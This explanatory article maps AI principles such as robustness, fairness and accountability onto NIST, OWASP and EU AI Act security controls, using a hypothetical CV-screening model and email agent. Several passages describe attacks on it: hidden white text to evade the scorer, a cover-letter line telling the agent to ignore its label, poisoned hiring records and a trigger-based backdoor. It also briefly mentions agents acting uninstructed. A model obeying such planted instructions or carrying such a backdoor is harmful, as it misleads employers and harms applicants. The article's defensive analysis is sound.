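# How AI safety principles such as robustness, transparency and accountability relate to security controls

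## What do AI principles ask for, and what do security controls do?

AI principles are properties that governments, standards bodies and companies expect artificial intelligence systems to have, such as accuracy, robustness, transparency and accountability. Security controls are technical or organisational measures that lower the risk from attacks. An organisation that runs an AI system is usually responsible for both, and often assigns them to different people. For example, a policy team writes that the system must be robust and accountable, while the security team maintains a catalogue of controls. Somebody then has to work out which principles those controls can help meet.

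There are many lists of AI principles, and they overlap a good deal. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted one in 2019. An expert group of the European Commission published another the same year, with human oversight near the top. The most useful list for a security reader is in the *AI Risk Management Framework* from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), because NIST also publishes a widely used catalogue of security controls. The framework is voluntary and was published on 26 January 2023. Version 1.0 is still the published text, but NIST is revising it, partly for political reasons. According to a notice at the head of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the White House AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Of the characteristics on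 the framework's list, fairness seems the most likely to change.

### The NIST characteristics

The list itself has seven entries, which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) calls the characteristics of trustworthy AI.

| Characteristic | What NIST means by it |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system meets the requirements of its intended use and goes on meeting them. Accuracy and robustness belong here. |
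| Safe | Under defined conditions, the system does not endanger human life, health, property or the environment. |
| Secure and resilient | Protections keep out unauthorised access and use, and the system withstands unexpected events or degrades gracefully. |
| Accountable and transparent | People who deal with the system can get information about it and its outputs, and those who build and run it answer for the outcomes. |
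| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how the system reached an output and what that output means for its purpose. |
| Privacy-enhanced | The design safeguards anonymity, confidentiality and people's control over facets of their identity. |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Developers and operators look for harmful bias and reduce it, including bias that nobody intended. |

NIST treats validity as the base for the other characteristics, and its diagram shows accountability and transparency as a column alongside them all. Security is one of seven characteristics, and NIST says that a highly secure but unfair system is undesirable, as is a secure system that gives wrong answers. The characteristics can also conflict. Accuracy and robustness may be in tension, and some privacy techniques reduce accuracy when data is sparse.

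The placement of robustness can confuse security readers. NIST uses an international standard's definition, the ability to maintain performance "under a variety of circumstances", which does not require an attacker. Inputs designed to fool a model appear in a different row, under security.

All seven are goals. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgement in each setting, so a team that reads "accountable" in a policy has no instruction it can carry out on a server.

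### A system that screens job applications

NIST's draft outline of security guidance for predictive AI (2026) includes a recruitment example. An employer uses a model to scan candidates' CVs, predict who will succeed and automate the first round of screening. The employer updates the model after seeing how interviews and hires turn out. The model may run on the employer's own machines or a cloud provider's, and its input comes from the public.

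Suppose applicants upload a CV and cover letter through a public web form. A model that the employer trained on earlier applications and their outcomes scores each new application, and a cut-off turns the score into a label, "interview" or "reject". The employer has also attached an agent, an AI system that takes actions as well as producing text. The agent runs on a language model and reads each application with its label, emails the candidate, and books interviews in the recruiters' calendars. After each round of hiring, the employer adds the new outcomes to the training data and updates the screening model.

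This system is difficult to defend because strangers write its input and its past decisions help shape its next version, since only the people it let through get the chance to succeed or fail in the job.

Security teams start from assets, which are simply the things worth protecting. Here they include the following.

| Asset | What could go wrong | Who bears the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants' documents | Someone copies home addresses and work histories | Applicants |
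| Hiring records for retraining | Someone changes the outcomes | Future applicants whom the updated model misjudges, and the employer |
| The screening model and its cut-off | Someone steals, replaces or alters them | Applicants, the employer, and the supplier if there is one |
| The agent's access to email and calendars | Someone steers the agent into sending false offers or fraudulent links | Candidates, recruiters, and anyone else who trusts the employer's address |
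| The application service | Someone floods the form on the closing day | Applicants who miss the deadline, and the employer |

If the employer rents the model from a cloud provider, it is still responsible for some of the controls in the table. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of a guide maintained by a volunteer community of security practitioners, says that the supplier operates the model and the machines that serve it, while the customer remains responsible for the security of its application, its identities, its monitoring and the permissions of any tools the model can use. Even with an excellent supplier, the employer could give the agent far too much access to its mail server.

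### Security in its own terms

Security people traditionally try to protect three properties: confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read something, and it is lost when a folder of CVs leaks. Integrity means that only people with permission can change something, and it is lost when someone doctors hiring records. Availability means that a system works when its users need it, and it is lost when a web form stops working under junk traffic. NIST uses the same three properties to define a secure AI system.

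OWASP defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction, and it counts manipulating a model's behaviour in unwanted ways as modification. The definition therefore covers attacks that an older reading of integrity would leave out because they do not change the model itself. For example, somebody can craft a CV so that a model gives it the wrong label, without altering a file or stealing a password. Under OWASP's definition this is tampering, and the security team has to deal with it.

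An adversary is a person or group working against the owner's interests. A threat is something harmful an adversary could cause, and a vulnerability is the weakness that would allow it. An attack is a deliberate act meant to make a system misbehave, leak information or stop working. In the screening system, a dishonest candidate is an adversary. The possibility that he hijacks the agent is a threat, and the vulnerability is that the agent follows instructions in any text it reads. He attacks when he uploads the file. Deciding which wrong outputs count as attacks is harder than this example suggests and needs a separate test.

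Practitioners sort controls by when they act:

- Preventive controls stop an attack from succeeding. The employer might accept only certain file formats, or deny the agent any access to payroll.
- Detective controls reveal an attack under way or already over. The employer might log every email the agent sends and have someone review the log.
- Corrective controls limit the damage and restore normal service. The employer might suspend the agent and go back to last month's model.

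A single measure can belong to more than one group. Corrective controls provide much of what NIST calls resilience, the ability to return to normal function after an unexpected adverse event. NIST uses "security" to cover resilience as well as avoiding attacks and protecting against them.

A control catalogue is a numbered list of such measures, general enough for many organisations to pick from. NIST's catalogue is Special Publication 800-53. Each entry has a short code and a name, such as AC-06 Least Privilege (giving each person, program or model only the access its task needs), AU-02 Event Logging, SI-10 Information Input Validation and SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures. Organisations don't apply the whole catalogue. They start with a baseline, which is a set of controls NIST has selected for systems of low, moderate or high impact, and then adjust it.

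The recruitment case comes from a draft overlay, which is a ready-made adjustment for one kind of situation. To build the overlay, NIST matches attacks from its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning to controls in the catalogue. It identifies the controls that an organisation with the moderate baseline should already have, and then tailors the selected controls to the use case. For Least Privilege, the tailoring consists mostly of specifying who counts as a user. The organisation should set minimum access rights for models and data pipelines as well as for people and services. NIST plans to finish the series of overlays in 2027, so the details may change.

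Some controls in the catalogue are useful even when nobody has sabotaged anything. For the predictive overlay, NIST also proposes automatic voltage controls, which guard against an unsteady power supply, and environmental alarms, which warn of conditions such as heat or humidity that could damage the machines. Another proposed control is called Accountability and Traceability, a name that would also fit in a list of AI principles.

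NIST puts a middle layer between the principles and the catalogue. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, explains how the documents relate. The AI framework covers responsible use broadly and refers readers to NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a voluntary guide, as one of the tools for managing cybersecurity risk. The profile sets priorities among the Cybersecurity Framework's outcomes for organisations that use AI or face attackers who do. The overlays are the most practical layer and turn outcomes into specific controls with specific settings.

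### Four attacks

Most of the controls in such a catalogue predate the current wave of AI. They deal well enough with stolen passwords and unpatched servers, which the screening system also faces. Four other attacks exploit the way models learn and respond.

Two of these attacks come through the input. Evasion is shaping an input so that a model gives a wrong result that the attacker wants. For example, a weak candidate adds hidden white text to the margins of his CV, using phrases the screening model has learned to score highly, and the model labels him "interview". Prompt injection is placing instructions in a language model's input so that it follows them instead of its operator's. For example, a cover letter includes a line telling the agent to ignore the label and book an interview for tomorrow. The same file can contain both attacks, but they affect different parts of the system. The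 screening model only produces a score, so a misleading CV can at worst make that score wrong, whereas an injected instruction could make the agent send mail.

The other two attacks target how the model is made. Data poisoning is altering training data to change what a model learns. For example, someone with access to the hiring records could mark successful recruits from one college as failures, so that after the next update the model scores that college's graduates lower. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, an insider at the supplier could make the model answer "interview" for any CV that mentions a certain invented certificate, while treating all other CVs as usual. Poisoning is one way to plant a backdoor, but someone who can edit the model file can do it directly.

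OWASP divides these attacks the same way, listing evasion among threats that come through the input and data poisoning among threats during development. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, NIST's draft taxonomy (Hamin et al., 2026), uses more dimensions, classifying attacks by type of machine learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. NIST published the draft on 9 November 2026 and is accepting comments until 18 December. In its announcement, NIST (2026) says the new edition focuses on attacks on agents, which suggests that the agency expects trouble there.

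These documents use "super intelligence", or SI, where earlier ones used "AI". Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* traces the change to a September 2026 executive order that set the term for federal agencies. The term does not indicate how capable the systems are.

### Harm with a breach and without one

Harm is injury or loss to people, organisations, property or the environment. Safety is the absence of unacceptable harm from a system's behaviour, but definitions differ on which harms count. The definition NIST adopts covers danger to life, health, property and the environment. If a hiring model wrongly rejects a qualified applicant, she loses a job, but it is doubtful that this counts as a safety problem under that definition. NIST would more naturally treat it as a problem of validity or fairness. People who write about AI safety often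 use the word more broadly, to mean keeping a system's behaviour from hurting anyone. In that sense, a model that rejects thousands of good candidates is unsafe, and so is an agent that sends them fraudulent links.

A security breach can cause such behaviour by changing the data, settings or input that a model's output depends on. If an intruder steals an administrator's password and changes the cut-off, the model computes the same scores as before and the software reports no error, but qualified people are rejected. The harm falls on applicants who have no dealings with the intruder and no way of knowing that he exists.

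An AI system can also behave unsafely when nobody has attacked it. If the employer hired mostly from two universities in the past, a model trained on those hires may mark down everyone else. The people it rejects never get to show what they can do, so each update can make the mistake worse. Or the agent might misread a calendar and cancel forty interviews. Both failures can happen while every password is safe and every file intact. Security can also fail without affecting how well the model works. If a thief copies the archive of CVs, the applicants lose their privacy, but the model sorts applications as well as before.

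NIST has begun to build this distinction into its advice on handling incidents. *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), its notice of the report from a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants, separates attacks on AI systems from harms that arise through misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. The trade publication MeriTalk reports in *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* that the agency is considering two parts for its revised incident response guide, one for cybersecurity incidents and possibly a second for the other harms.

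That is a sensible way to divide a manual, but the person on duty may not know which part applies. Suppose that rejections of qualified nurses double in a week. Someone may have poisoned the hiring records, or a new form of nursing certificate that the model has never seen may have come into use. The recruiter can't tell the two apart.

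## How do security practitioners map AI principles onto their own controls?

If an employer's AI system rejects twice as many qualified nurses as it did a week earlier, the employer has an accuracy problem, possibly a fairness problem, and perhaps an attack. Its security team has to know which of these to handle before anyone has found the cause. Practitioners have several ways to decide this in advance. OWASP's guide divides the work by who is responsible for it. NIST's control overlays start from a list of attacks and match controls to them. NIST's Cyber AI Profile starts from results that any cybersecurity programme should achieve and explains how AI changes each one.

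A team's starting point affects which problems it notices. A hiring model that became biased through training on untampered records fits clearly into OWASP's scheme but barely fits into the overlays, because no attack caused the bias.

### OWASP divides by responsibility

OWASP breaks responsible AI into four responsibilities.

**Responsible use** means controlling the harm that comes from the combination of what a system does and what its owner uses it for. OWASP gives the example of selecting job candidates, which it considers responsible if there are proper bias tests and a meaningful review. The main control is governance, including an impact assessment while the system is still an idea. For the screening system, somebody should ask at that stage whether a model should reject people at all.

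**Standard performance** is how often the model's outputs are right for its task when nobody is attacking it. OWASP treats standard correctness, its term for accuracy without an attack, as outside security and assigns it to the people who engineer the data and the model.

**Standard impartiality** means that the model doesn't systematically mistreat protected groups, such as people of one ethnicity or gender. It is narrower than an absence of bias, because OWASP defines bias as any systematic error. For example, a program that always predicts a share index ten points too high is biased but doesn't discriminate against anyone.

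**Security** covers attacks and has two goals, protecting correctness and protecting confidentiality. Availability is traditionally a separate third property, but here it falls under correctness, on the reasoning that a model that gives no answer hasn't given a correct one.

The division would be too neat if it ended there, since several measures help with more than one responsibility. Safety, for OWASP, depends on sufficient correctness wherever harm is at stake, on measures that soften the consequences of wrong behaviour, and on security. Since a model can act unsafely without an attacker, safety and security people share an interest in the following:

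- oversight, meaning people or automated checks that can correct or stop the system, together with least privilege;
- continuous validation, which is repeated testing of the model against a protected test set;
- transparency, which includes warning users how far they can rely on the system;
- explainability, which can help users check whether a particular result is right.

According to OWASP, privacy staff also have an interest in transparency, and explainability also concerns the business function that relies on the output and, where the law requires explanations, the compliance department.

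Under this scheme, the data team would own the investigation in the nurses' case. The security team would join because someone may have poisoned the hiring records, and both teams would look at the same validation results. This works well if the employer has a data team and somebody in charge of responsible use. OWASP advises people whose main job is security to start with security alone and branch out once they have a solid grasp of it. That is sensible advice for an individual, but if a small company hires only a security specialist, nobody may ever take up the other three responsibilities.

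### The overlays start from attacks

NIST builds its overlays from existing controls because AI systems run on ordinary computers. According to NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases*, the SP 800-53 controls let organisations manage risks to AI with methods similar to those any software requires.

Each entry in the NIST outline gives the control's code and name, whether it is in the moderate baseline, the stages of the model's life at which it applies, any assumptions, how NIST tailors the control, and the codes of the relevant attacks. NIST can tailor a control by changing the requirement, by recommending a value for a setting that the catalogue leaves open, or by adding to the discussion, explanatory text that organisations use as they see fit.

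In each of the outline's eleven worked examples, NIST adds to the control's discussion but doesn't change its requirements. In one, on vulnerability scanning, it also recommends how often to scan. If the finished overlay resembles the outline, most of its AI content will be advice, and an organisation could probably pass an ordinary assessment of these controls without following it. Six of the eleven controls are outside the moderate baseline, so an organisation that had implemented only that baseline would have to add them.

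The method helps a security team that must defend its budget, because every control comes with a threat to justify it. But it has no obvious place for a problem without an attack code, such as bias learned from genuine records. This could change, since NIST invited reviewers to point out gaps and suggest controls that the catalogue lacks.

NIST's overlays are late. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the US fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025, then moved the target in its January outline to the third quarter, which ended in June. That outline is still the newest text, according to NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, updated on 20 October 2026. On that date NIST renamed the project to match the new federal term but did not change the documents it had already issued. The overlays are also based on the 2025 edition of the attack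 taxonomy, which NIST is now revising. Organisations will not have to use the overlays even when they are finished.

### The Cyber AI Profile starts from outcomes

The Cybersecurity Framework consists of 106 outcomes under six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Each outcome is a result, without instructions for reaching it. For example, one outcome is that an organisation identifies, validates and records the vulnerabilities in its assets.

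For each outcome, Megas and colleagues note what AI changes in three areas: securing AI systems, using AI in defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Where AI makes no difference, they write that standard cybersecurity practices apply. They also propose a priority from 1 to 3 for each outcome in each area, a choice they describe as subjective. Level 3 is "foundational", which they say does not mean low.

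The profile also lists SP 800-53 controls beside most outcomes. These come from a crosswalk that NIST made for the Cybersecurity Framework in general, so they are the controls that usually support an outcome, not controls chosen specifically for AI.

AI principles are scattered across the profile. Transparency comes under an outcome about services that outsiders depend on, where Megas and colleagues recommend telling users what the system is for, how it makes decisions, when it makes mistakes and what to do about them. They give this the highest priority for securing AI systems. Accountability comes under roles and responsibilities, where they advise making a human responsible for what an AI system does. That outcome has a higher priority for AI used in defence (1) than for securing AI systems (3), perhaps because a defensive system that blocks traffic by itself can do damage within seconds.

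An outcome doesn't require an attacker, so the profile can include ordinary failures that the overlays would struggle to place. But this makes the profile less clear, because Megas and colleagues list concept drift and error-amplifying feedback loops among "new attack vectors", next to data poisoning. Concept drift is a loss of accuracy that happens because the world has changed since the model was trained, as when a nursing college redesigns its certificate. The screening model creates a feedback loop when it learns only from the people it let through. A security team should know about both problems, but neither is an attack, and a team that files them as attacks may waste time looking for an intruder.

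Megas and colleagues published the draft on 16 December 2025 and took comments until 30 January 2026. At the time, NIST planned to release a fuller public draft during 2026. It held three working sessions in April and May, but in mid-November its *Cyber AI Profile* page still gave the status as reviewing comments and listed no later draft.

### One row per principle

The table below combines the schemes. "Stated" means OWASP or NIST makes the connection itself. "Inferred" means the connection comes from comparing the documents, and neither body has endorsed it.

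| Principle | The part security takes | OWASP control | Nearest SP 800-53 control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Errors that an attacker causes, and protection of the tests that reveal errors | Continuous validation (stated) | CM-04 Impact Analyses (stated); SA-15(01) Quality Metrics (inferred) |
| Robustness | Inputs that an attacker has chosen | Detect adversarial input (inferred) | SI-04(02) Automated Tools and Mechanisms for Real-Time Analysis (inferred) |
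| Safety | Limits on the damage a misbehaving system can do | Oversight and least model privilege (stated) | AC-06 Least Privilege; SI-17 Fail-Safe Procedures (both inferred) |
| Fairness | Bias that an attacker introduces | Unwanted bias testing (stated) | CM-04 Impact Analyses (stated) |
| Transparency | Warnings about reliance, and care over details that help attackers | AI transparency (stated) | SA-05 System Documentation (inferred) |
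| Explainability | Explanations that help people notice a manipulated result | Explainability (stated) | No close match (inferred) |
| Accountability | Records of who or what did something | Monitor use (inferred) | SA-08(22) Accountability and Traceability (stated, in the control's name) |

Some of these matches are weak. For fairness, NIST says only that a small configuration change could introduce bias. For transparency, SA-05 covers documentation for a system's administrators and users. The users of the screening system are recruiters, so the employer could comply fully without telling applicants anything. Explainability has no close match because the catalogue's controls are suited to recording what a system did, such as rejecting an applicant, rather than explaining why it did so.

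Bias testing can help detect security problems. OWASP maps its controls to the joint guidelines for secure AI development from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and its US counterpart, CISA. It lists continuous validation and unwanted bias testing under the guideline on monitoring a system's behaviour. If a model suddenly starts rejecting graduates of one college, for example, someone may have tampered with it. But a test for sudden changes compares a model with its earlier version, so it won't detect unfairness that was already there.

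### Accuracy in all three schemes

Suppose the employer wants to update the screening model after a round of hiring. Under OWASP's scheme, the employer first assigns the work. The data team decides how accurate the new model must be and measures its accuracy. The security team protects the hiring records and the test set from tampering, and the two teams share the results.

The overlay gives more detailed guidance through two controls. The first is CM-04, Impact Analyses, which in the catalogue requires an organisation to analyse changes to a system for their security and privacy effects before making them. In its tailoring for predictive AI, NIST warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour, introducing bias or drift or affecting the accuracy of outputs. It therefore extends the analysis to machine learning libraries, the data pipeline and the model's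 behaviour. For example, the employer might install a new version of the software that extracts text from CVs, which skips the right-hand column where many nurses list their certificates. A traditional review would check the new version for known security holes, while the extended one should also check how it affects the scores.

The second control, SA-15(01), Quality Metrics, requires a system's developer to define quality metrics at the start and provide evidence of meeting them. NIST says the metrics can include acceptable levels of trust and reliability for the training data and algorithms, as benchmarks for resilience against known attack types. NIST doesn't expect an organisation to deploy a model that misses its metrics. It also assumes the same metrics apply whether the organisation trains the model or buys it, so the organisation could write them into a supplier's contract.

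The employer might, for example, require the model to agree with a panel of experienced recruiters on 90% of a fixed set of past applications, and to still reject 95% of weak CVs after a tester has added hidden text to them. The first threshold is for standard accuracy and the second is for accuracy under attack. NIST's wording clearly covers the second, and the first also qualifies because the organisation defines its own metrics.

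NIST cites the same attack code for both controls, and in its 2025 taxonomy that code stands for evasion. The label suits a test with hidden text but fits poorly with the lost column of certificates, which involved no attempt to deceive. In practice, a control is listed because of an attack, but it also catches many errors that no attacker caused.

The profile also leads to CM-04, but through an outcome about managing changes. Megas and colleagues recommend version control for hardware, software, configuration values and training data. They also warn that it can be difficult or impossible to predict how a change will affect a model without making the change and testing the result. This complicates CM-04, which requires the analysis before the change. The obvious solution is to make the change on a copy first, and the further controls NIST proposes for the overlay include CM-04(01), Separate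 Test Environments.

A second outcome, about learning from evaluations, raises the question of which metric to use. Megas and colleagues say that accuracy often fails to reflect whether performance is adequate. Hiring illustrates this because most applicants don't get the job. In a hypothetical pool of 1,000 applicants, 100 are suitable. The model labels 60 applicants "interview", and 50 of them are suitable.

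- Accuracy is the share of all labels that are right. The model was right about 50 suitable and 890 unsuitable applicants, so its accuracy is 940/1,000, or 94%.
- Precision is the share of "interview" labels that were deserved: 50/60, or about 83%.
- Recall is the share of suitable applicants who got the label: 50/100, or 50%.

A hiring model that is 94% accurate has turned away half of the good candidates. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is about 0.63, but you can't tell from it which of the two is low. Megas and colleagues therefore caution against using F1 when one kind of error matters much more than the other. A busy recruiter will care about precision, while a suitable applicant cares about recall. Choosing between them means deciding whether errors that affect recruiters matter more than errors that affect applicants, and a security team has no special competence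 to make that choice alone.

### The EU AI Act keeps the principles apart

The EU AI Act turns several of these principles into legal duties. It classes systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates as high-risk, and it has separate articles on logging, transparency, oversight and accuracy for such systems.

| Article | Subject | What it could mean for the screening system |
|---|---|---|
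| 12 | Record-keeping | The system automatically logs events such as scores and emails |
| 13 | Transparency towards the organisation using the system | The provider supplies instructions that include the model's accuracy and known limits |
| 14 | Human oversight | A recruiter can overrule a label or stop the system |
| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | The provider declares accuracy figures and protects the model against manipulation |

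The duties are separate, so meeting one does not excuse missing another. A clean penetration test report is evidence for the cybersecurity part of Article 15, but it doesn't show whether a recruiter can overrule the model. The employer in the example trained its own model, so it probably has a provider's duties as well as a user's.

The EU AI Act covers some principles more directly than SP 800-53, where they fit badly. Article 10 requires providers to examine training data for possible biases, whether or not anyone has tampered with it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. OWASP says the law requires explainability for only a small set of use cases, and hiring appears to be one of them.

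The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them, as the National Law Review reported that month in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as machinery.

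The articles are short, and technical standards are supposed to fill in the detail. The relevant one for cybersecurity is prEN 18282. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard, and OWASP, which contributed 70 pages to it, still lists it under that name. A provider that follows a standard is legally presumed to have met the duties it covers only after the standard is finished and the European Commission has cited it in the EU's Official Journal. The same community also contributed 70 pages to ISO/IEC 27090, a separate international standard on AI security. OWASP describes the community's founder, Rob van der Veer, as currently working on it, which suggests that it was also unfinished. An employer that wants to name either standard in a contract should check the edition first.

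### What the mapping leaves out

Two things are missing from every security column, however generously one fills in the table.

The first is fairness itself. Suppose the employer's model undervalues nurses who trained abroad because past recruiters did. Every file is intact, the agent has exactly the access it needs, and the impact analysis shows no change in behaviour because the model was biased from the start. The employer could implement the whole moderate baseline and still reject the same people. OWASP at least assigns this problem an owner, under standard impartiality. According to NIST, the overlays aim to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, and Megas and colleagues limit the profile to cybersecurity.

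The second is a harmful intended use. An employer might tell its data team to score applicants on how likely they are to join a union, and the model might do this accurately without anyone attacking it. Security controls would then protect the harmful system by stopping outsiders from altering the cut-off, keeping the service running on the closing day and preventing a whistle-blower from copying the model. OWASP handles intended uses under responsible use, through governance and impact assessments, but a security team cannot impose either on a board that wants the system.

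### Does putting safety under security narrow it?

Some people object that once an organisation treats AI safety as a branch of security, it will address only harms caused by an attacker. They usually cite what happened to two government institutes as evidence.

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks or commit fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The center has since changed its name again, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* calls it the Center for Advancing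 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

The American case is weaker evidence than the British one. Neither of the new American names mentions security, and "innovation" replaced "safety". Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, presented the change as freeing companies from regulation. In his view, earlier officials had used national security as cover for censorship and rules that held companies back. That is a dispute about how much government should regulate, and it would have arisen regardless of what safety and security people thought of each other.

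Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, defended his change on other grounds, saying that the institute's work would stay the same and that a sharper focus would protect the public from people who wanted to use AI against them. Another argument for the move is practical. Security departments already have staff on call, tested procedures and the authority to take a system offline, all of which safety teams often have to borrow.

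The institutes' later work gives Kyle considerable support. In July 2025 the British institute launched a fund for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems act as their developers intend, whether or not anyone is attacking them. The American centre has also worked on harm that no outsider causes. In October 2026 it published incident practices with two US security agencies. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, these practices concern agents that take significant actions without being instructed to. The practices do not count behaviour caused by prompt injection or a deliberate backdoor as uninstructed. Both bodies therefore still deal with dangerous malfunctions, and the prediction that they would care only about attacks was wrong.

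The critics are right that a security focus leaves out bias, and the British government has said so about its own institute. An institute can reasonably leave discrimination to an equality regulator if the regulator has the staff to test hiring models. Similarly, a company can move its responsible AI work into the security department if someone else still tests for bias. The security department will respond quickly to a poisoned training set because it is used to handling that kind of problem, but it is less likely to notice a hiring model that discriminates against nurses who trained abroad.

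## Which accuracy failures count as attacks?

A model can reject a good nurse because someone tampered with it or because its prediction was wrong. OWASP regards AI output as always essentially a guess, so even a well-built model that nobody has tampered with will give some wrong answers. OWASP makes the data team responsible for those errors and the security team responsible only for errors that an attacker causes.

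Whether an accuracy failure counts as an attack does not depend on how much harm it causes. OWASP's examples of harmful errors that need no attacker include a self-driving car that runs a red light and a model that wrongly declines a loan.

Errors and attacks have different causes, but their controls overlap. OWASP treats hallucination (fabricated content that a model presents as fact) as ordinary incorrectness. It also warns that people underestimate how likely a model is to be wrong or to have been manipulated, and its main remedy for both is least privilege. An agent that has no means of sending job offers can't send a false one, whether it made the offer up or an applicant planted it.

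### NIST sorts attacks by what the attacker wants

In the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues also exclude inaccuracy that arises without an adversary. They classify attacks partly by the attacker's objective, using three objectives that correspond to the traditional security properties and a fourth for generative AI.

| Objective | What the attacker tries to do | Example in the screening system |
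|---|---|---|
| Availability breakdown | Disrupt other people's timely and reliable access | Someone floods the application form on the closing day |
| Integrity violation | Make the system perform badly at its task and produce output that suits the attacker | A weak candidate gets the label "interview" |
| Privacy compromise | Obtain restricted information from the system | An applicant gets the agent to email him a rival's CV |
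| Misuse enablement | Get round technical limits that the owner has put on the system's use | A stranger gets the agent to write a scam letter that its language model would normally refuse to write |

An attacker can use the same technique for different objectives. Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under all four objectives and data poisoning under both availability and integrity. Someone who corrupts the hiring records to get one friend hired violates integrity. If he corrupts them enough to make the model useless to everyone, NIST would call it an attack on availability, even though the server still answers every request.

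For predictive systems such as the screening model, the definitions of availability and integrity attacks both include the words "deliberate interference". This wording suits a catalogue of attacks, where the writer knows what each attacker wants. It is less useful to a recruiter who has only a list of rejected nurses, because the list doesn't show whether anyone interfered deliberately.

### A test with three questions

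OWASP's definition of security depends on whether an act is unauthorised. NIST's definitions depend on whether somebody interfered deliberately and on what the interference was meant to damage. Neither body publishes a combined test, but together their definitions suggest three questions to ask about a failure:

1. Did someone act to cause it?
2. Did that person lack the authority to do so?
3. Did it harm a security goal, meaning confidentiality, integrity or availability?

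If all three answers are yes, the failure is an attack. "Someone" here means a person, so an AI agent that breaks into another system without being told to needs separate treatment.

A person can cause a failure without meaning to. For example, an engineer who installs a faulty text extractor causes thousands of bad scores, even though she was trying to improve the system.

Being allowed to use a system doesn't give someone the authority to control it. Any applicant may upload a document through the public form, but the employer hasn't given applicants the right to direct its agent. An access log won't show which applicant was an attacker, because the attacker used the form the same way everyone else did.

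It is more useful to read integrity narrowly and ask whether the system's data, settings or behaviour have departed from what its owner authorised. If every wrong output counted as a loss of integrity, every failure would pass the third question, and asking it would be pointless.

| Case | Did someone act to cause it? | Without authority? | Security goal harmed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar document format | No | Not applicable | None | Not an attack |
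| Drift | No | Not applicable | None | Not an attack |
| Biased hiring history | No, recruiters made the decisions but weren't trying to make a model fail | No | None | Not an attack |
| Keyword stuffing | Yes | Depends on the method | Integrity, if the text deceives only the model | Disputed |
| Hidden instructions in an application | Yes | Yes | Integrity, and confidentiality if the agent sends data out | Attack |
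| Poisoned hiring feedback | Yes | Yes | Integrity | Attack |
| Employee's unauthorised prompt change | Yes, though perhaps with good intentions | Yes | Integrity | Disputed |
| Server fault | No | Not applicable | Availability | Not an attack |

The server fault shows that harm to a security goal isn't enough to make a failure an attack. The failed disk stops applicants from submitting anything, as a flood of junk traffic would, but nobody intended the harm. The security team may still help to restore the service.

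The most uncomfortable result in the table is that the biased history does not count as an attack, because the recruiters had the authority to make those hires. The harm to nurses who trained abroad could still be greater than anything a dishonest applicant achieves, and it may be illegal.

Hidden instructions are clearly an attack, even if the agent ignores them, because someone put them there to steer it. The person who sends the document may not be the attacker, though. A job applicant, for example, might have downloaded a CV template without knowing that its author had hidden an instruction in the footer.

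Deliberately poisoning feedback is clearly an attack, but it is usually hard to prove. A manager's permission to record how each recruit performed doesn't extend to inventing failures. However, the records of a manager who invents failures look similar to those of one who judges harshly.

Keyword stuffing covers several practices. An applicant may copy words from the job advertisement to describe skills she really has, which is ordinary career advice. Another may claim a certificate he never earned, which is dishonest but would fool a human reader too, and employers already check references. A third may list keywords in white text on a white page. Vassilev and colleagues describe evasion as altering an input so that it stays similar to the original but the model makes the prediction the attacker chose. White text fits this description well because the recruiter sees the same page as before.

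A reasonable rule is to treat keyword stuffing as an attack when the applicant gives the model text that he hides from the recruiter. Some applicants would object that an employer who lets a machine read CVs has invited people to write for the machine. The employer can remove much of the doubt by stating on the application form that it forbids hidden text, which at least settles whether applicants are authorized to use it.

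The prompt change is disputed for a different reason. Suppose a recruiter, tired of the agent's long emails, edits its prompt to tell it to be brief, without the approval his employer requires. The agent then starts leaving out the interview address. The recruiter had no authority to alter a setting that the employer wanted to protect, but he was trying to shorten the emails, not lose candidates. If an attack strictly requires someone to act to cause the failure, this is a breach of the rules on changes rather than an attack. The security team should still deal with it, because the next person to use the same gap may intend harm.

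### What vendors pay for

Companies that run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report vulnerabilities, have to state in writing which accuracy failures count as attacks. Their rules mostly depend on what happened to the victim.

Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if it lets an attacker take another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the victim doing anything. If the victim has to click something, the rating drops one level to "important". Microsoft applies the same scale to evasion, which it calls input perturbation. Problems with the content of an answer, including unfair treatment of demographic groups, get no severity rating. Microsoft assesses them separately and decides only whether they are in scope for investigation.

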